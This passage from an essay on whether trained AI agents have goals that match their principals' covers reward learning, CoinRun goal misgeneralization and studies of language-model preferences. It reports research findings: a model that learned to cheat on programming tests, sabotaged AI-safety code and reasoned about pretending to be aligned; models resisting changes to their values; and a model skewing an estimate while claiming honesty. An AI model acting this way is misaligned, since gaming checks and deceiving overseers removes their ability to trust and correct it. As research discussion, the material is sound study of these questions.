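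Some moral philosophers use the same idea to "consequentialize" duties. They take a theory's verdicts about which acts are right and rank outcomes so that right acts always have the best outcomes. James Dreier, in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), argued that this is possible for very many moral theories if the ranking may differ from one agent to another. The usual test is a duty not to break a rule even to stop others from breaking it more often. An agent that wants as few violations as possible will commit one to prevent two. It will obey the duty if it instead ranks one violation of its own as worse than two by somebody else.

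This solution creates a problem for goal congruence. Suppose agents A and B both work for the principal and both have this duty about colleagues' accounts. Write (m, n) for a history with m violations by A and n by B. A must rank (0, 2) above (1, 0), and B must rank (2, 0) above (0, 1). If they shared one ranking, and it also ranked one violation by an agent above two by the same agent, it would go round in a circle:

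(0, 2) > (1, 0) > (2, 0) > (0, 1) > (0, 2)

Two agents that obey the same rule therefore cannot both match the principal's ranking if that ranking describes histories only by how often each agent broke the rule. The same difficulty arose with "I" in the second section, where two copies of a program each had the goal of getting the last slot for itself. A fuller description can avoid the circular ranking by including which violations each agent could have prevented. The principal then ranks histories by how well each choice complied with the rule, and the number of violations no longer determines the ranking.

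In *Consequentialize This* (2011), Campbell Brown denied that every moral theory fits the consequentialist format. On his definition, a consequentialist theory gives all agents the same ranking, so the duty in the example does not qualify as it stands. A theory that allows genuine dilemmas does not qualify either. If an agent must never use an account without permission and must never miss a promised delivery, everything it can do may sometimes be wrong. But a ranking of finitely many options always has at least one at the top, which consequentialism counts as right.

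Douglas Portmore defends consequentializing in *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011). He thinks it combines ordinary duties with the attractive idea that it is never wrong to bring about the outcome one has most reason to prefer. Critics reply that this gets the explanation backwards, since using the account makes an outcome worse only because using it is wrong. The objection matters to a designer mainly in new cases. An agent that has learned to rank "account used" low may borrow a colleague's van without permission, while one that understands why permission matters would ask first.

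### If every behaviour maximises something

A ranking seems to rule out less when it may take more into account. Skalse and Abate show how to construct a reward function for any policy that always does the same thing in the same state. The designer gives 0 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. Suppose an agent uses the colleague's account on Tuesdays and pays a courier on other days, for no reason. If the state includes the day, the designer can construct a reward function under which only this policy never loses a point. Once states include the whole history, the construction covers every deterministic way of behaving. Critics can then say that requiring an agent to share its principal's ranking of histories amounts to no more than requiring it to behave as she would like.

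They are right about the agent's best policy in a single environment, but a ranking also covers options the agent does not choose. Agent 1, for example, behaves perfectly until the affordable Friday service is full. To match someone's ranking, an agent must therefore agree with her about every choice that might arise, including choices between gambles, and not only about the choices she has seen it make.

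Critics can extend their construction by including the available options in the history as well. Sen describes a guest who takes an apple when the basket holds several but leaves the last one. No fixed ranking of "apple" and "no apple" fits both choices, but a ranking that treats "taking the last apple" as a separate outcome does. Critics could explain away any inconsistency this way. For example, an agent that preferred Friday this morning and Monday this afternoon could be maximising a ranking that includes the time of day.

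The answer is to limit which differences between outcomes count. John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. A principal can set a similar limit by naming the features she cares about, such as the day, the cost and whether the colleague agreed, before she sees how the agent behaves. If nothing but the day of the week explains when the agent uses the account, no ranking built from her features fits its behaviour, so it fails the test. The requirement still rules out some behaviour as long as nobody adds features afterwards to make the agent pass.

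Each feature she adds also makes agreement harder to check. Four outcomes form six pairs, and she could test the agent on all of them in an afternoon. The 3.5 billion histories of twenty steps form about six billion billion pairs, and most of those histories will never occur. She would have to infer the agent's ranking from a tiny sample of its choices, which works only if the agent has a fairly simple goal that carries over from one case to the next.

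## Whether trained systems have goals that can be compared

A principal can compare an agent's ranking with her own only if the agent has a ranking and she can find out what it is. Both conditions hold by assumption in the parcel example, where a table lists how much each agent values each outcome. Nobody has such a table for a real trained system. A designer could try to read the system's goals from its reward function, infer them from its behaviour, or ask it to choose between outcomes, but researchers have raised doubts about all three methods.

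### Reward and the goal a system learns

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that a reward function is not the goal of the agent it trains. He was mainly discussing policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's neural network directly so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, changes each weight w in the network after an action by:

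Δw = η·G·∂log π(a|s)/∂w

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, G is the return that followed, and η sets the size of the change. The last factor gives the direction to move the weight to make the action more likely. The return only multiplies this change, so it determines how strongly training reinforces whatever computations led to the action, and the agent need not represent the reward.

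Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations the agent uses to recognise rubbish and pick it up. The agent may later learn that it could press the button itself. If it cares about clearing up rubbish, it has a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to care about the button instead and leave the rubbish on the floor.

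In reply to the objection that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If agents are rewarded for reaching the only red object in the training environment, those that seek red objects do as well as those that seek reward. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest return, but they require the agent to try everything often enough. Real agents don't, so they can fail to learn to seek rewards they have never encountered, just as people don't become addicted to drugs they have never taken.

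Turner's claim has limits. He expects agents to have some weaker interest in reward itself, and he had not analysed agents that start out as language models. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A program that predicts the reward from each possible plan and carries out the best one clearly aims at reward, or at least at its prediction of it.

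If Turner is right about policy-gradient methods, a small distance between two reward functions does not show that agents trained on them have similar goals. The regret bounds from earlier sections still apply to any policy that scores better on the proxy, whatever the agent's goals are. But each bound holds only for a particular environment, and an agent's goals matter most when its situation changes.

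### A coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration is an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and collects a coin. The agent earned 10 points for collecting the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still made its way skilfully to the end of the level but often missed the coin.

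The reward function was correct, but in training the agent earned the same reward whether it pursued the coin or the end of the level. More training of the same kind would not have helped. *CoinRun* (2023) describes the same failure in agents that had trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became less common as they placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for their agent to find coins anywhere. This remedy is easy to apply once a designer knows which two things always occurred together in training, but much harder if she has not noticed.

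The evidence doesn't show even that the agent's goal was to reach the end. The agent may have learned only to keep going right and jump over obstacles. Every level ended on the right, so both descriptions predict the same behaviour. Telling them apart would require a level that ends on the left.

CoinRun agents were small and trained only on the game. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) studied a large language model. The researchers gave the model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed such cheating. One trick was to end the test program early with a signal that meant success. The model learned to cheat, and around the same time it started to misbehave in ways the training never rewarded.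 When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When asked simple questions about its goals, its reasoning included pretending to be aligned in half of its answers.

The researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The same reward for the same cheating led to very different behaviour elsewhere, depending on whether the instructions allowed it. This is good evidence that one cannot infer a system's goals from its reward function. It does not show that the model wanted reward for its own sake, since cheating on a test is also an unintended way of passing it.

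The design made bad results more likely, because the researchers taught the model the tricks and chose tasks where those tricks worked. After ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. If its goals differ between the two settings, no single ranking describes them.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

The next option is to infer the goal from what the agent does. The main difficulty, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell explained in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The second section mentioned this problem for people's choices.

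For example, suppose a designer watches an agent book the standard courier every week, although the economy and premium services are also available. As before, the standard courier delivers on Friday 80% of the time, the economy service 30% of the time, and both otherwise deliver on Monday within budget. The premium service always delivers on Friday over budget. If the agent is maximising expected utility, its choice implies two things:

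- 0.8·u(a) + 0.2·u(b) ≥ 0.3·u(a) + 0.7·u(b), which simplifies to u(a) ≥ u(b)
- 0.8·u(a) + 0.2·u(b) ≥ u(c)

All four agents in the table meet both conditions.

| Possible agent | a | b | c | d | Standard | Economy | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the principal's utilities | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 9.2 | 7.2 | 4 |
| Agent 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 6 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
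| Wants the parcel lost | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1,000 | 9.2 | 7.2 | 4 |

None of the three services ever loses a parcel, so the agent's choices give no evidence of how it values outcome d. The last agent behaves perfectly until it finds a service that might lose a parcel.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, with a preference for small rewards. If the rewards must lie between 0 and 10 and the preference for small ones is slight, this method gives 10 to outcome a and 0 to the other three, which would imply that the agent finds a Monday delivery as bad as a lost parcel. This guess fits the data, as do the four rows of the table.

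More varied choices narrow the possibilities. Suppose the standard courier is fully booked in a week when the economy service is certain to deliver on Monday. The agent's choice between economy and premium then shows the designer how it ranks b and c. Gambles would show how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another, as in the first section, as long as it always picks the option that is best by its own goals.

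### Separating goals from mistakes

Agents make mistakes, so behaviour depends on both a goal and a planner, the process that turns the goal into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to separate the two without further assumptions.

Suppose an agent always books a Monday delivery. It may want Monday and plan well, or it may want to avoid Monday and plan so badly that it always picks the option it likes least. It may also want nothing and have a planner that always books Monday. These explanations predict the same action in every possible situation, so further observation cannot distinguish between them.

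Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not settle what its goal is. An explanation in which the agent wants nothing needs little more than a description of its behaviour, and reversing both the goal and the planner in an explanation adds almost nothing to its length. A more sensible explanation, such as that the agent wants Friday but misreads timetables that cover two carriers, may well be longer. Inferring a goal therefore requires an assumption about which actions are mistakes. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, for example that someone who walks into a glass door didn't want to. But they know roughly how other people go wrong, and have much less experience of how a trained system does.

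Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) make assumptions of this kind explicit in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They had language models play three games in which a player's own payoff can conflict with the group's payoff, equality or the environment. They then estimated the weight each model gave to these four things together with five ways its choices might fall short: discounting the future, looking only one step ahead, choosing imprecisely, repeating its last move and occasionally choosing at random. If the estimates ignored the second of these, a model that looks only one step ahead could seem selfish, because it misses the later benefits of cooperating.

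This approach predicted new choices better than one that assumed perfect planning. This shows that a plausible list of failings can be useful, though it does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the list leaves out the perverse planner. Estimates from one game also helped predict choices in the others. But estimates from a set of 15 established tests of preferences did not consistently predict how the models played, which is a reason for caution about the method that most studies of language models' preferences use.

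### Asking language models to choose

That method is to ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers. In the best-known study, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models such questions about 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer A or B. The researchers asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always said A would count as indifferent.

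They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they treated each utility as varying around an average μ with a standard deviation σ. The chance that the model picks x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For instance, if x's average is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. If utilities fitted to some of the model's answers also predict its other answers, a single ranking describes its choices well.

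The fit improved as models became more capable. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes, compared with 25% for random answers. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

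Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less willing to accept changes to their own values. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. If they are right, one could compare a model's ranking directly with a principal's, using the measures described earlier.

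### Different questions, different rankings

The forced-choice format may create some of the order that these studies find, because a model has to choose even if it has no preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues did not replicate in a model that was given an indifference option. They also gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

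Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how allowing neutral answers affects the match between the values models say they prefer and the values their choices favor. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then to choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where those values conflict. They ranked each model's values separately for each part. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose every time, the correlation between its two rankings was only about 0.2. When it could answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the first part, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When models could give neutral answers in both parts, the correlation was around zero or negative for many of them.

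The rise to 0.7 suggests that some preferences are real, and that forcing models to answer questions on which they have no view had obscured them. The collapse is harder to interpret. Some models gave almost only neutral answers, which Mahajan and colleagues discarded, so the last correlations rest on few choices. They suggest that the ranking has many gaps, but do not show that those models' actions contradict their values. A comparison with the principal's ranking should leave the gaps unfilled.

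Wording can matter even more than format. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested four versions of a question about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Switching between versions shifted the share of utilitarian answers by 69 to 100 percentage points. However, models do not react to every change. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), GPT-4o chose between products for a shopper. Telling it that nine in ten customers keep a product, rather than that one in ten return it, affected its choices as much as a 22.3% change in price. Changing a rating from 4.8 out of 5 to 9.6 out of 10 had no effect.

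Many models also tend to choose whichever option comes first. This matters less if it only breaks ties, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that the bias mostly affected choices between options of nearly equal utility. But a utility function can fit a model's choices well and still change with the format of the options. For Qwen 3 8B, one parameter of the fitted utilities was 0.33 when the options were in a compact table and 0.19 when they were in neutral sentences, though the fit explained about 90% of the variation in both cases.

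Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a model may have several rankings. They gave seven models four sets of 50 items to compare, including jokes and moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Such circles could arise in the same way as the three partners' circular majority vote in the previous section. If a model answered each question as one of those partners, picked at random, it would choose courier over rail, rail over van and van over courier, each two thirds of the time.

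Their main test is stricter than counting circles. If a model prefers x to y and y to z, it should choose x over z at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. Nearly all the models failed on nearly every task, even with the prompt and order fixed, so one ranking with the same random noise on every item cannot explain their answers. This does not quite refute Mazeika and colleagues, who let the noise differ between outcomes. For example, a model may be very unsure how to rank "arrives whenever the courier likes". It may then choose Friday over Monday 98% of the time and Monday over this outcome 54% of the time, but Friday over this outcome only 72% of the time. These choices fail the test even though the model has a single ranking. Noise of this kind cannot explain true circles like the one about the athlete.

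The number of rankings that best explained the moral choices ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to nearly 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, although the method is less reliable when there are as many as five. If a model does answer from several rankings, its average may match the principal's even though few of its individual answers do.

### Choices with consequences

In most of these studies the model's answer has no consequences, but Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. Models had to choose between a shorter and a longer version of a task, between two questions to answer, or between two pieces of professional work. They chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would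 be unwelcome. Given the most and least popular kinds of question, a model would typically choose the most popular 97% of the time.

Wang and colleagues found, as did Mazeika and colleagues, that more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. Several models had a large bias towards the option in one position, but Wang and colleagues corrected for it, so it does not explain the pattern. Their result counters the objection that such rankings are only hypothetical. However, it covers only which of two offered tasks a model picks, and they define a preference as no more than a stable disposition to choose.

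Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether a model will work harder for an outcome it prefers. They fitted utilities for seven models using Mazeika and colleagues' method, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of further choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If its text won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the texts without knowing which outcome each was written for.

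| What differed between the two prompts | Text that won | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked or low-ranked outcome | Highly ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make an effort, or none | With the appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or none | Harmful outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when asked to, but not for the outcomes they said they preferred. This is the strongest evidence that a model's coherent answers may have little to do with what it does elsewhere. But outcomes can matter, since the models wrote worse when success would pay for something harmful. The high- and low-ranked outcomes were often both good causes, such as saving the lives of people from two different countries. A person may also prefer one charity to another without writing a better essay for it.

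Preferences do affect other kinds of behaviour. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how many spots all living giraffes have in total, and mentioned that the answer would decide whether a donation went to a good or a bad cause. Most models gave different estimates depending on which answers would help the good cause. When an answer below 40 million would help it, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, revised its estimate several times while insisting that it was being honest, and settled on 36 million. In another test, when asked to choose at random between two leisure activities, GPT and Gemini models, and some Claude models, more often picked the one they had said they preferred. In a preliminary experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

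Many of these effects were small, and Betley and colleagues do not claim that models pursue the same values in every context. The contrast with the essay competition may arise because a slight preference can tip an uncertain estimate or a supposedly random choice, while better writing takes sustained effort. If so, a model's ranking might accurately reflect what it prefers without indicating how much effort it would make to get it.

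### Useful descriptions and inconsistent people

Defenders of goal congruence can reply that their criterion doesn't require a system to have an inner goal. The first section defines an agent as a system that people can usefully describe as pursuing goals. Someone playing against a chess program, for example, does well to assume that it wants to win, whatever is going on inside it. Chawla and colleagues likewise say only that models behave *as if* they had preferences, and make no claim about what produces this behavior.

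This is a reasonable answer, but a description may be useful only for some cases. Utilities fitted to a model's answers predict its further answers very well but don't predict the quality of its essays at all. A principal wants to know what the agent will do in cases she cannot check in advance, so she needs some reason to think the description extends to them.

Evidence that a model chooses by using an internal ranking of outcomes would be a reason to say it has goals. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple programs, called linear probes, to predict an outcome's utility from the activity inside a model, and the probes were more accurate in larger models. The activity therefore contains information about the ranking, but the model may not use that information to choose. To find out, researchers would have to alter the activity and see whether the model's choices change to match.

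Another reply is that people are inconsistent too. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a study of more than 2,000 people, found both the Allais problem from the first section and the effect of describing the same result as a gain or a loss. Both appeared again when the researchers repeated the questions. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that language models were more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure instead of practical use. Such cues push people in the same direction. If this kind of inconsistency showed that a system has no goals, it would show that people have none either.

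The reply helps the defenders less than it seems to, because it also makes the principal's side of the comparison uncertain. Suppose she and an agent have the same ranking, but each gets one question in ten wrong. Their answers will agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. The average Kendall's tau is then 0.64, slightly less than the 0.67 that Agents 1 and 2 scored with real disagreements.

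Asking people what matters to them may not help much. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the stated priorities of 1,396 people with their ratings of answers from AI models. Features that were not in the survey, such as length and formatting, were at least as closely related to the ratings as measures of the qualities that were. In an experiment on risky choices, *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that an AI system could predict people's decisions better from their past choices than from their description of what they wanted. As few as two choices could be as informative as the description.

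Evidence that people have goals comes from what they do over long periods, not just from questionnaires. People save for years to buy a house, change jobs to afford it and look elsewhere if a sale falls through. The evidence for language models comes mostly from short tests, which are poorly suited to revealing this kind of persistence.

### Telling a goal from a habit

If a parcel agent keeps booking Monday deliveries, the easiest way to check whether it prefers them is to change details that should not affect its choice. The designer can list the Friday service first, rename the services, rephrase the request, or let the agent say that it has no preference. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applied such checks to 30 models and treats a choice that flips with the labels or the order as a response to how the question is presented, not a preference.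 Passing these checks shows less than failing them, because an agent with a consistent habit can also pass them.

Blocking the usual route is more informative. If the Monday service disappears from the menu, an agent with a habit books something else or stops, while an agent that wants Monday might book the Friday service and ask the depot to hold the parcel over the weekend. Moving the coin in CoinRun was a test of this kind. The designer can also make Monday more expensive and see how much the agent will pay, and whether it pays about the same when the request comes by email instead of through the booking page. She can also tell it that the recipient will be away on Monday. If it then switches to Friday, it wanted Monday only because it thought Monday served the recipient.

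The results are most informative if the researcher states in advance what a supposed goal predicts in a new setting. Abels and colleagues did this when they used preferences from one game to predict choices in another, and Zhou and Ackerman did so when they moved from choices to essays. The new settings should include long tasks that the agent does unsupervised, because Anthropic's cheating model behaved well in conversation but badly elsewhere.

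None of this rules out the agent that wants to avoid Monday and plans perversely, because it passes and fails the same tests as one that wants Monday. The designer can ignore the difference as long as the agent stays the same, but it would matter if she improved the agent's planning. The perverse planner would then start to deliver on Friday, while an agent that wants Monday would only get better at arranging Monday deliveries.
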